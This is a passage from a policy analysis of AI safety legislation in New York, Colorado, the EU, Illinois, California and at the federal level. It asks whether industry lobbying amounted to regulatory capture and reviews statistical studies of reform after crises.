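Many companies and investors opposed New York's RAISE Act. The Computer & Communications Industry Association asked for a veto, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called some definitions too broad or unclear and said the bill endangered smaller companies, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying on bills of this kind, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz supports, ran Google ads against the bill that cost almost $60,000 and appeared more than six million times, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*.

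Some of them also wanted roughly what Hochul proposed. San Francisco Public Press reports that OpenAI and Leading the Future lobbied her to align the bill with SB 53. Dayen, executive editor of *The American Prospect*, notes that a representative of the trade group Tech:NYC had told *The New York Times* that it wanted the bill to look more like California's law. Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. After she signed the bill, Tech:NYC (2025) praised the alignment as a step towards clearer expectations for companies operating in several states.

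The evidence is more mixed than this sequence suggests. Bores also held a fundraiser for Hochul that raised about $250,000, so she had money from both sides. Her spokesperson denied that donations affect her decisions. Lapowsky's sources said her draft went further than Tech:NYC had asked, since the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's.

Parts of the rewrite also do little for the largest developers. The passed bill covered smaller models trained on the output of a frontier model, a technique called distillation. One of Lapowsky's sources said that this clause would have covered the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that dropping it "let China off the hook". American developers had no obvious reason to want a rival exempted. The revenue threshold helps start-ups that spend heavily on training before they earn much. That suits venture capital firms, and Gounardes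 said he felt "a lot of pressure from the VC community". But the threshold could also have come from Hochul's staff copying California's text.

The main alternative explanation to lobbying is a wish for uniform rules. A company that operates in both states saves money if it can write one safety plan, and the public may gain if officials can compare reports. But a wish for uniformity does not explain why the weaker text became the model, and Hochul accepted different deadlines and fines. Federal pressure may also have contributed, since President Trump announced an executive order against state AI laws in the same week as her proposal. The order would have made a bill close to an existing law look safer.

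Public opinion does not explain the change. San Francisco Public Press cites polls in which 84% of New Yorkers supported the RAISE Act, and 73 of the 79 letters to legislators were in favour. But neither figure shows that voters would have punished Hochul for amending it, and few would have noticed a new definition of a safety incident.

### Colorado's AI Act and its replacement

Colorado's 2024 AI Act addressed a different problem, algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful unequal treatment produced by an automated system. The act covered systems that help make important decisions about jobs, housing, health care and education. Developers of these systems and organisations using them had a duty of care to prevent such discrimination. Organisations using them also had to run risk management programmes and assess the systems' impact, and the act required reports to the attorney general.

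Governor Jared Polis signed it with stated reservations. Attempts to amend it failed in the 2025 regular session and again in a special session he had called partly for that purpose. On 14 May 2026 he signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which removes all the duties just described, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

Colorado's new law relies on disclosure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that it applies when automated technology materially influences a consequential decision about a consumer. People must be told that such technology affected them. If the decision goes against them, they can correct inaccurate personal data and in some cases ask for a human to reconsider. EPIC notes that the law exempts many of the industries most likely to make these decisions. The law is due to take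 effect in January 2027.

Musk's AI company xAI sued to stop the old act in April 2026, arguing that it violated constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and the Justice Department moved to join the case. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The order kept things as they were while the case continued and did not decide whether the act was lawful. Polis signed the replacement 17 days later.

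The lawsuit alone is a poor explanation for the new law, because the governor had wanted changes for two years before xAI sued. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the new text to a bipartisan legislative committee, which responded to wider worries about overregulation, including federal efforts to override state laws. The sponsors included the Democratic leaders of both chambers, and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes broad support in both parties. The votes do not show whether legislators thought the old duties were unworkable, feared an expensive court case, or both.

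### The EU's rules for general-purpose models and the Omnibus

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties similar to those in the American frontier laws. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses systemic risks. The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine developers for breaching them until a year later.

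European companies and governments tried to soften these rules during the drafting. Wei and colleagues interviewed experts who described Cédric O's lobbying for Mistral, and in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding duties. The final Act kept binding duties but excused openly released models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risks. The three governments may have been repeating arguments from their national companies, or they may equally have wanted a domestic AI industry for their own reasons, such as jobs or less dependence on American suppliers.

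In 2026 the EU postponed a different part of the Act, the duties for high-risk systems. A law known as the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants, so the delay resembles Colorado's rewrite more than New York's. The Omnibus did not delay the main duties for general-purpose models, which were already in force.

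The delay has an administrative explanation. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were still unfinished when the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. The delay also fits a political change. Birhane and colleagues point out that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had previously called for "simplification" and by October 2025 was openly advocating deregulation. Her change of emphasis shows that the Commission wanted lighter rules, but not who persuaded her.

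### Federal attempts to override state laws

Federal policymakers tried repeatedly to limit state AI laws between mid-2025 and July 2026. In the boldest attempt, Republicans attached a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to a budget bill. Such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so the moratorium would have avoided the filibuster.

Opposition to the moratorium came from both parties. Forty state attorneys general objected, according to EPIC, and 260 state legislators signed a letter against it. Members of the House Freedom Caucus, a group of conservative Republicans, also criticised it. In a poll cited in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #57* (2025), 50% of Republican voters opposed the moratorium and 30% supported it.

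On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin probably exaggerates the opposition, because a last-minute compromise had just collapsed and senators who liked the idea had little reason to vote for it once it was bound to fail. Supporters then tried to put a moratorium into the annual defence bill, which also failed, according to Dayen.

The administration turned to measures that did not need a vote in Congress:

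- Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds.
- In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Only Congress could turn it into law.
- On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. It would treat a law like Colorado's 2024 act as preempted to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law, Broadband Breakfast reports.

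None of these measures overrides a state law by itself, so their effect depends on how state officials respond to the threat of a lawsuit or a loss of funds. A state with a weak legal position or a tight budget has more reason to back down. Colorado rewrote its act while the Justice Department was trying to join a lawsuit challenging it, but Connecticut and Illinois went ahead with new laws.

Preemption by executive action may even have encouraged some states to legislate. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker said Congress and the president should have passed a similar law and accused many of them of being "captive to special interests". Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* argues that the longer Washington fails to regulate, the more time states have to raise the standard that a later federal law must match.

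### Connecticut and Illinois

The trade group CCIA failed to stop Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law of 2026. It opposed the bill at a committee hearing in March. Broadband Breakfast reports that on 7 May CCIA requested a veto, warning that the bill could create a fragmented set of rules. Governor Ned Lamont signed the bill anyway. CCIA may still have won concessions earlier, so the final text could be weaker than the first draft.

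Illinois's SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, goes further than the California and New York laws because it includes the audit requirement that both states had dropped. Most of its other requirements resemble theirs. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and they face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also protects employees who disclose violations.

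The yearly audits begin in January 2028 and require an auditor with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains each deviation and recommends improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

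Industry was divided over the Illinois bill, so its passage was not simply a loss for industry. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while TechNet and the American Innovators Network opposed it. TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The House passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators voted against it.

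The two developers may have supported the bill because they considered audits cheap, as Transformer suggests, or because they expected a group of similar state laws to become a national standard. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a Senate committee that aligned rules in Illinois, California and New York could help create "a de facto national direction of travel". Or the developers may have wanted credit for backing a bill that was likely to pass anyway.

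Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped to shape the bill, pointed out that auditors check only whether a company follows its own framework. The law lets developers decide what to promise in these frameworks, so a company could follow a poor one perfectly and still release a dangerous model.

At the signing of the Illinois bill, its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, argued that the dangers were real. He cited a mass shooting that he called AI-inspired and an attack on a water utility in which, he said, the attackers had used AI. These incidents may have helped him persuade some colleagues. But the text built on laws that California and New York had already written, which is what Kingdon would expect when a problem attracts attention and a proposal is ready.

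### Do these cases meet the test for capture?

The test for capture requires that a policy outcome went against the public interest and that industry influence helped cause it. One defensible public purpose of the frontier laws is to let authorities learn of dangerous failures before people are hurt. For Colorado's act and the EU's high-risk rules, it is to keep automated decisions from harming people unfairly. Anyone who rejects these purposes will reach different verdicts in the second column.

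| Case | Did the outcome move against the stated purpose? | Did industry influence cause it? | Verdict and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed | Probably, for a year; Newsom disputed that the bill would protect the public | Industry campaigned for a veto; his stated reasons only partly explain his later choices | Not proven; low confidence either way |
| SB 53, late changes | Yes, for reports of theft and for whistleblowers | Companies asked for narrower whistleblower protection; nobody has identified who requested the other cuts | Plausible capture of one clause; low to moderate confidence |
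| RAISE Act, rewrite | Yes, for early reports and the ban on risky releases | OpenAI and investors sought alignment with California; uniformity and federal pressure also fit | The strongest case for capture; moderate confidence |
| Colorado, replacement | Yes, unless the old duties were unworkable | xAI sued, but the governor had wanted changes earlier | Not proven; low confidence |
| EU, general-purpose duties and Omnibus | Little for general-purpose models; a delay for high-risk systems | Companies lobbied; national industrial policy and missing standards also fit | Not proven; low confidence |
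| Federal override attempts | No state law had lost its force through them by July 2026 | Industry groups supported a national standard | Attempted influence, not capture; fairly high confidence |
| Connecticut's SB 5 | Not through the veto that CCIA sought | CCIA failed to stop the bill | No capture at the signing stage; fairly high confidence |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No, it added a check on developers | Two developers backed the bill, while trade groups opposed it | No sign of corrosive capture; fairly high confidence |

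The new laws do not look like attempts to keep out small competitors either. In California, New York and Illinois, the heaviest duties begin at $500 million in revenue, so most newcomers are exempt from them. A growing company might dislike reaching that threshold, but it would already earn enough to pay for a safety plan and an auditor.

Even the RAISE Act does not meet Carpenter and Moss's stricter standard for capture, which requires deliberate action by industry and a consistent or repeated shift in policy. Companies could sincerely have believed that having the same rules in two large states would serve everyone. California and New York narrowed their reporting duties in the same way, but because New York copied California's wording, the two changes are closer to one piece of evidence of a repeated shift than to two.

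A few unreleased documents would help show whether companies captured this legislation. Wiener's correspondence from September 2025 would show who wanted the audits removed from SB 53. The requests Hochul's office received before she drafted her proposal would show whether anyone asked her to change the clause on reporting stolen weights. If no company did, the case for capture of that clause would be much weaker.

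These bills are also an unrepresentative sample, since all of the state bills reached a governor. CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Most of the rest probably failed for ordinary reasons, such as poor drafting or lack of time. But when a committee chair shelves a bill, there is no veto message or final text to compare with the first draft, so companies' greatest successes could be among bills that few people have heard of.

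## When developers ask to be regulated

OpenAI and Anthropic supported Illinois's audit law, and in August and September 2026 they backed two California bills on AI auditors. A company that asks for regulation may believe in it. It may also expect the rules to hurt its competitors more, or hope that a mild rule will prevent a strict one. Free-market critics of AI safety laws stress the harm to competitors, which Carpenter and Moss would call entry-barrier capture.

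### How safety rules could protect large developers

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that large AI developers may have good reason to seek regulation. Spelled out, the case needs five premises:

1. Following a safety law costs money however small the company is. Somebody has to write the safety plan, check the legal details and pay the auditor.
2. A large developer can spread this cost over far more revenue.
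3. Small rivals threaten large developers' profits, so large developers gain more from their rivals' difficulties than they pay to comply.
4. Large developers have the lobbyists and technical knowledge to get such rules written, while companies that do not exist yet have no lobbyists at all.
5. The public ends up worse off, with higher prices and less innovation.

This can happen even when everyone involved is sincere. R Street relies on the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists", named after two groups that both favoured bans on selling alcohol. Baptists objected to drink on moral grounds, and bootleggers wanted less competition from legal sellers. In AI, safety campaigners play the part of the Baptists. Their warnings make a rule look public-spirited, so it is less risky for politicians to pass one that also suits large companies.

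R Street thinks competition gives developers a strong motive to ask for regulation. It cites research showing that the lead in AI has passed between five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023. Developers are clearly under pressure, but much of it comes from other large companies, and a law that binds Google, OpenAI and Anthropic alike does little to protect any of them from the other two.

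The philosopher Thomas Metcalf also warned in the journal *AI & Society* in 2025 that AI safety regulation could lead to capture. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has made similar accusations, and Wei and colleagues cite it among companies whose accusations seem to serve their own interests. The firm invests in AI start-ups, and its founders helped fund Leading the Future. It therefore has a motive to exaggerate, though its investments also give it some knowledge of what a start-up can afford.

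### What thresholds do to the argument

The argument is strongest against a law that covers every developer. In this invented example, compliance costs each covered company $5 million a year.

| Company | Annual revenue | Cost if the law covers everyone | Cost if it covers only revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | $20 billion | 0.025% of revenue | 0.025% of revenue |
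| Medium-sized developer | $600 million | 0.8% of revenue | 0.8% of revenue |
| Small developer | $20 million | 25% of revenue | Nothing |

If the law covers everyone, the small developer loses a quarter of its revenue and may have to close. Suppose three such companies close and the large developer earns an extra $10 million from each one's customers. It gains $30 million at a cost of $5 million, so it should welcome the law. With the threshold, the three small companies stay in business and keep their customers, while the large developer still pays $5 million.

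The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois all use the $500 million threshold for their main duties, as does the federal draft of June 2026. Complying with these laws may still have a large fixed cost, but small companies do not have to pay it.

The FRONTIER Act uses a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that a threshold based on today's most advanced models will later cover many more, including models from small companies that may be unable to comply. Suppose a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs $100 million and the price of computing halves every two years. After six years, the same run would cost $12.5 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

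Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let a developer build an equally capable model with fewer operations and stay below the threshold. A fixed threshold could therefore burden small companies and still miss dangerous models. Ball would rather regulate companies than individual models. A revenue threshold does roughly that, but it misses a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and few customers.

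Lobbying over the EU's AI Act also fits poorly with the idea that developers want to burden small rivals. One expert told Wei and colleagues that industry had tried to raise the Act's computing threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. A large company that wanted to keep out newcomers would have tried to lower it.

Regulation can still harm small companies that fall below its thresholds. A hospital might refuse to buy software from a start-up that has not had a safety audit, even if no law requires one. Dickinson warns that early regulation can lock in early designs. If auditors base their methods on how today's largest developers train models, a newcomer with a different approach may struggle to pass. Researchers would have to look for these effects in contracts and audit standards, since they would not appear in the text of the laws.

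### California's two laws on AI auditors

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. No developer has to hire one. A developer that does may pay market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

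AB 1405 regulates the auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls that companies need to comply with state law on AI, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They may not audit systems they helped build, and individual auditors may not negotiate a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, so the final text does less to stop an auditor from going easy on a possible future employer.

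Neither law imposes a compliance cost on small developers, so the argument about fixed costs hardly applies to them. It may apply better to auditors, because registration could keep some of them out of the market, although the state can charge no more than the programme reasonably costs to run. The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its rules on independence and the content of reports if they follow their profession's standards, and their own licensing board investigates complaints against them. Those standards may be just as strict, but a small group of AI researchers that wants to sell audits cannot use this route.

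SB 813 gives large developers some influence over the standards. It requires the agency to set up working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety. It lists start-ups only among the groups that the agency should consult "as appropriate". The engineers know the technology, but they could favour methods that suit their employers.

#### A legal shield that did not survive

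The first version of SB 813 offered developers much more. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the 2025 draft would have let private organisations certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Ball, who was a fellow at the bill's sponsor, Fathom, similarly proposed that developers accept private oversight in exchange for protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model.

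Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argued in 2025 that companies use "AI safety" against other kinds of regulation, partly by steering attention to voluntary standards that industry controls. The 2025 draft fits their argument well, because a private safety certificate would have weakened people's claims under ordinary injury law. Legislators later removed the presumption, and under the signed law a court may consider an audit, but the audit does not decide the case.

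The signed law could still serve the purpose that Yew and Judge describe if legislators treated voluntary audits as a reason not to require any. But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CIO Dive that the laws were a small step in the right direction and that she expected more required audits to follow.

California's record gives reason for doubt. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 813* (2026) lists several bills that once contained a requirement to hire outside auditors, including SB 53 and a law on companion chatbots. By July 2026, California had not enacted any such requirement.

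The committee thought the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may conduct audits and to what standard. It based this partly on a letter opposing AB 1405 from the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups. They described AI auditing as "virtually non-existent" and asked for independent, certified professionals. Yet TechNet opposed SB 813, which would help create such a profession, and the Chamber opposed it unless it was amended. Some of their objections were specific to that draft. The Chamber doubted that the proposed seven-member commission could set standards for industries as different as health care and finance, and TechNet feared that states would adopt incompatible rules.

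Legislators then dropped the commission and gave its remaining work to the Government Operations Agency. Earlier drafts had placed it in an agency led by Rohit Chopra, formerly the top federal consumer finance regulator. Companies might have preferred a less experienced regulator, but AB 1405 already relied on the Government Operations Agency, so legislators may have wanted one agency to run both programmes.

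Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* reports that Anthropic endorsed the bills in August and that OpenAI announced its support hours before the governor signed them. The legislature finished voting on SB 813 on 30 August, so OpenAI's announcement came too late to help it pass. A developer also gives up very little by endorsing a voluntary scheme, so the two companies' support for compulsory audits in Illinois is better evidence of what they will accept.

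### Why Anthropic might want regulation

Anthropic has asked for more than any of these state laws require. In 2024 it wanted government, industry and academics to develop outside testing gradually. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation modelled on aviation. According to the committee's analysis, he wanted outside experts to test the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted to keep models that failed to meet high safety standards from the public, and to let the authorities reverse a release.

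The simplest explanation is that developers who ask for regulation believe it is needed. Amodei's proposal would let a regulator block Anthropic's own products. The company also suggested government or pooled funding for outside evaluators, so that no evaluator would depend on a single developer, whereas SB 813 lets developers pay their own auditors. But a proposal carries little risk for Anthropic while Congress is unlikely to adopt it. Anthropic would give stronger evidence of its belief by backing a bill that was close to passing and would delay one of its own models.

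Developers may also ask for regulation to gain a commercial advantage, though probably not over small companies. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark criticised New York's RAISE Act partly because it might endanger small companies, which he would be unlikely to do if Anthropic wanted to drive them out. But he may have cited small companies because they made a more sympathetic argument than Anthropic's own costs.

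Anthropic could gain more from rules that burden large rivals. Suppose a law requires $45 million of safety testing a year. A developer that already spends $40 million pays only $5 million more, while a rival that does no testing pays the full $45 million. A revenue threshold does not remove this advantage if both companies are above it. The advantage would not by itself amount to capture, because the public may want the law to make careless companies catch up.

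R Street mentions a third motive for companies that expect regulation anyway, which is to prevent a harsh bill by supporting a mild one. This could explain support for SB 53, which followed the much stricter SB 1047. Meta also called SB 53 a positive step, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, so supporting a light law does little to distinguish Anthropic from other developers. The wish to prevent a harsher law is a weaker explanation for Amodei's proposal, which goes further than the laws states had passed.

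Anthropic may have all three motives, and its gifts to the nonprofit associated with Public First are consistent with each. Its reaction to particular amendments would be better evidence, because the motives would lead it to make different choices about them.

| What changes | If conviction dominates | If commercial advantage dominates | If fear of stricter rules dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| An amendment makes the bill safer but costs Anthropic more than its rivals | It supports the amendment | It opposes the amendment | It opposes the amendment unless the alternative is worse |
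| An amendment exempts a large rival that does little testing | It objects because the danger remains | It objects because the rival saves money | It has little reason to object |
| The threat of a stricter law disappears | It keeps supporting the bill | It keeps supporting the bill | It loses interest |

The first row is the most useful for telling conviction from commercial advantage, since Anthropic would object to a rival's exemption with either motive. Researchers would also need to know what Anthropic's lobbyists asked for in private. Wei's interviewees thought many companies were less supportive of regulation in private than in public, but they gave no evidence about Anthropic's requests on these bills.

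### Asking for a federal law to replace state laws

A developer can ask for a new law and still want less regulation than it already has. Suppose a company spends $20 million a year complying with ten state laws, and a federal law that overrides them would cost it $8 million. The company would save $12 million a year if the federal law passed, so it has a reason to support it, although it would oppose the same law if the states had done nothing. Companies below the states' revenue thresholds would save nothing on these duties because they are already exempt. Preemption can therefore benefit large developers even when the thresholds prevent the rules from acting as a barrier to smaller competitors.

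Developers have said they prefer federal rules. When Newsom signed SB 53, KQED quoted Clark saying that federal standards "remain essential to avoid a patchwork of state regulations". CIO Dive reports that on the day Newsom signed the two auditor laws, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that it would prefer the federal government to require independent assessments, and called California's laws a step in the right direction. Developers might say this because they want weaker rules, or because they would rather follow one strong rule than several different ones.

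A federal law can be stronger than the state laws it would replace. According to the committee's analysis, the June 2026 federal draft would require large frontier developers to engage a licensed auditor twice a year. Illinois requires an audit once a year, and California doesn't require one. Auditors under the federal draft would also judge whether a developer's safety plan was adequate, whereas the Illinois audit mainly checks whether the developer has followed the plan and the law. On audits alone, the federal draft would protect the public better than the Illinois law does.

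The comparison also has to cover the other duties and allow for future changes. A federal law might match every state law on the day it passes but prevent states from responding to a new danger five years later. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would limit states in this way on the subjects it covers. Its restriction is narrower than a ban on all state AI laws, which would also displace rules on discrimination and be a much more direct example of what concerns Yew and Judge.

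Floor preemption, which would leave stricter state laws in place, is a practical test of what a developer wants. A company that mainly wants safety duties should accept it, though it may complain about the paperwork. If a company supports the federal duties only when they displace stricter state laws, its aim is probably in large part to escape those laws.

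## Statistical studies of reform after crises

Accounts of reform after a disaster usually start with a law and work back to the accident that preceded it. This can explain how one reform came about, but not how often accidents lead to reform, because it leaves out the accidents that led to none. Several research groups have counted both kinds of case after earthquakes, storms, mass shootings and financial crises. None studied AI, so their results are a guide to what usually happens after a shock, not a forecast for AI laws.

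### Why lists of famous reforms mislead

A study selects on the outcome when researchers choose cases based on how the cases turned out. The table below illustrates the problem using 100 invented accidents, 10 of which led to a new safety law within two years.

| Accidents | Followed by a law | Not followed by a law | Total | Share followed by a law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 90 | 100 | 10% |
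| Heavy press coverage | 9 | 81 | 90 | 10% |
| Little press coverage | 1 | 9 | 10 | 10% |
| A bill already drafted | 6 | 14 | 20 | 30% |
| No bill drafted | 4 | 76 | 80 | 5% |

Across all 100 accidents, those with heavy coverage led to laws no more often than those with little, while those preceded by a drafted bill led to laws six times as often as those without one. A historian who studied only the 10 laws might wrongly conclude that coverage matters more, because nine of them followed heavy coverage and only six followed a drafted bill.

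Even the full table doesn't show that the accidents caused the laws, since legislatures also pass safety laws in years without accidents. If 8 of 100 similar places without an accident passed such a law in the same two years, the accidents would account for only about 2 of the 10 laws. A good study therefore needs to include places or periods without a shock, as well as shocks that weren't followed by reform. Researchers should also choose events by a measure such as the number of deaths or the height of a flood. If they choose events that people remember, they may be selecting on the outcome again, because people remember some accidents for the laws that followed.

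### Do shocks raise attention?

In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. In a lecture, *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* (2005), he explained attention to a disaster with five factors: media coverage, damage and deaths, the scope of the event, how many people speak up about it, and their attitude to existing policy. This model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes.

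Birkland also found that when witnesses before Congress discussed a particular earthquake or hurricane, they talked mainly about disaster relief. Witnesses on earthquakes discussed the national programme for reducing earthquake damage mainly when they were not talking about a specific event. Attention to a disaster may therefore go to helping its victims rather than preventing the next one. Birkland's evidence covers only American politics, and a hearing can put a subject on the agenda without leading to a bill.

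Mass shootings provide a stronger test because they are hard to predict and frequent enough for statistical analysis. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) compiled data on 169 mass shootings, and on 20,409 firearm bills and 3,199 firearm laws from all 50 US states between 1990 and 2014. They counted a shooting only if it killed at least four people, was unrelated to gangs or other crime, and included at least three victims who were neither relatives nor partners of the attacker.

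Luca and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a state has 20 gun bills in the year before a shooting and 25 in the year after, while similar states without a shooting go from 20 to 22. The first state gained five bills, but two of those probably reflect a national trend, so the estimated effect of the shooting is three bills. The method assumes that both groups of states would have followed the same trend if there had been no shootings. To check their results, the researchers assigned imaginary shootings to states at random 1,000 times, and found that their tests detected effects no more often than chance would explain.

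A mass shooting increased the number of gun bills in the state by about 15% in the following year, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Each additional death raised the number by about 2.3%. An extra hour of gun-related coverage on the main evening news programmes was associated with 13% more bills, but deadlier shootings also get more coverage, so the two effects are hard to separate.

Legislators seem to have responded more to the drama of mass shootings than to the total harm. Mass shootings accounted for about 0.13% of American gun deaths in the period. By a rough estimate, one death in a mass shooting had the same effect on bills as about 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides. Luca and colleagues warn that the estimate is imprecise and that the two groups of victims differ in other ways.

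Disasters outside the United States can also raise public concern. Galanis and colleagues compared surveys from before and after the European windstorms of 1990. The share of people seriously concerned about global warming rose in every country they examined, and rose most where storm damage was largest relative to GDP. In Luxembourg, where the damage came to 3% of GDP, the share rose by 30%. The comparison covers few countries, so one or two could strongly affect the pattern.

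Politicians do not always share the public's concern. Galanis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wappenhans and others of European parties' public communications, which found that Green parties briefly paid more attention to the environment after severe weather but mainstream parties did not. Voters may therefore notice an event while the parties that could pass a law do not respond. The mass-shooting results are consistent with this, because a few committed legislators can introduce 2.4 extra bills without help from their party's leaders.

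### Do shocks change coalitions?

Researchers have more often studied how shocks affect votes than how they affect particular donors or committee chairs. In *Sticking to One's Guns*, Yousaf (2021) also used difference-in-differences and found that mass shootings reduced the Republican vote share by 1.7 percentage points in the counties where they occurred. Comparing successful with failed mass shootings gave a similar result, which makes it less likely that the counties were already turning against Republicans for other reasons.

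A loss of 1.7 percentage points would defeat a Republican who would otherwise have won a two-party race with 50.5% of the vote, but not one who would have won with 60%. The effect is also local, so it could leave control of a state legislature unchanged. Yousaf's estimate shows that Republicans lost votes, but not that any legislator changed position on guns as a result.

In *Resolving Debt Overhang*, Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2013) studied politics after financial crises in a large sample of countries. They found strong evidence that voters become more ideologically extreme and that ruling coalitions become weaker, whether or not those coalitions were in power when the crisis began.

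Mian and colleagues were less certain that these changes block reform. In an earlier version of the paper, they wrote that polarisation results in legislative stalemate and makes meaningful reform less likely, but in the published version they called the evidence for stalled reform "less clear-cut". The later wording is safer to rely on, and citing the paper as proof that crises prevent reform means relying on its weakest finding.

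A crisis can also weaken a government without weakening the coalition that blocks reform. If a governing coalition that wants a banking law falls from 55 of 100 seats before a crisis to 48 afterwards, it needs votes from parties that dislike the law, and those opponents gain a veto. Concentrated interests may also cope with a crisis better than the public does. Mian and colleagues found that creditors in the United States used the political system more effectively to protect their interests during the 2008–09 recession, through bailouts.

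The main difficulty with this study is that crises do not strike countries at random. Countries with weak governments may be more likely to have one, in which case some of the weakness came before the crisis. It is also hard to compare politics before and after a crisis that lasts for decades. According to Mian and colleagues' online appendix, Argentina was in a debt crisis for 21 of the 36 years from 1975 to 2010.

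*Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?* (Glaus, Gavilano and Ingold, 2024) reviews Swiss flood regulations from 1848 to 2020 and identifies when their basic approach changed. It separately identifies major floods from records of water flow and risk. This avoids selecting on the outcome, because the study includes floods whether or not a reform followed.

Glaus and colleagues concluded that a flood changed the basic approach only if it was severe and came when a strong coalition already favoured change or was promoting it. Attention in the press and in parliament mattered less. Because they examined only severe floods, their evidence that severity is insufficient is stronger than their evidence that it is necessary. Their method, which reconstructs the sequence of events around each flood, also relies more on judgement than counting bills does, and Swiss politics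 may be unusual.

If the Swiss pattern holds elsewhere, shocks help existing coalitions more than they create new ones. The gun and banking studies are consistent with this, though neither followed individual coalition members. None of the studies measured how often a shock leads a donor to stop giving or a company to break with its allies, which is the change that matters most to AI safety bills.

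### Do shocks produce laws?

The largest test of whether disasters lead to reform found no effect. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, studied 85 countries that had joined an international plan for reducing disaster risk. Each government rated its own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as early warning and public education. The researchers compared each country's average rating for 2007–2011 with its average for 2011–2015.

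They then checked whether countries that had suffered unusually frequent or severe disasters in 2007–2011 improved more than the rest. They judged "unusual" against each country's own history, because a flood that would shock one country may be routine in another. For this they used a database of 10,976 events since 1970, and measured severity by deaths, people affected and economic losses. The correlations with policy change were very weak and slightly negative, in both rich and poor countries and for different types of disaster.

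Sixty-three of the 85 countries reported some improvement. Someone who studied only the countries with severe disasters might have seen many improve and credited the disasters, but countries without severe disasters were improving too.

Similar disasters also had different results. Japan and Chile both suffered economic losses far above their long-term averages. Chile's rating rose by 0.85 points, the second-largest rise, while Japan's did not change, even though the period included the 2011 earthquake and tsunami that caused the Fukushima nuclear accident. An average effect near zero can therefore include some disasters that led to reform and others that impeded it.

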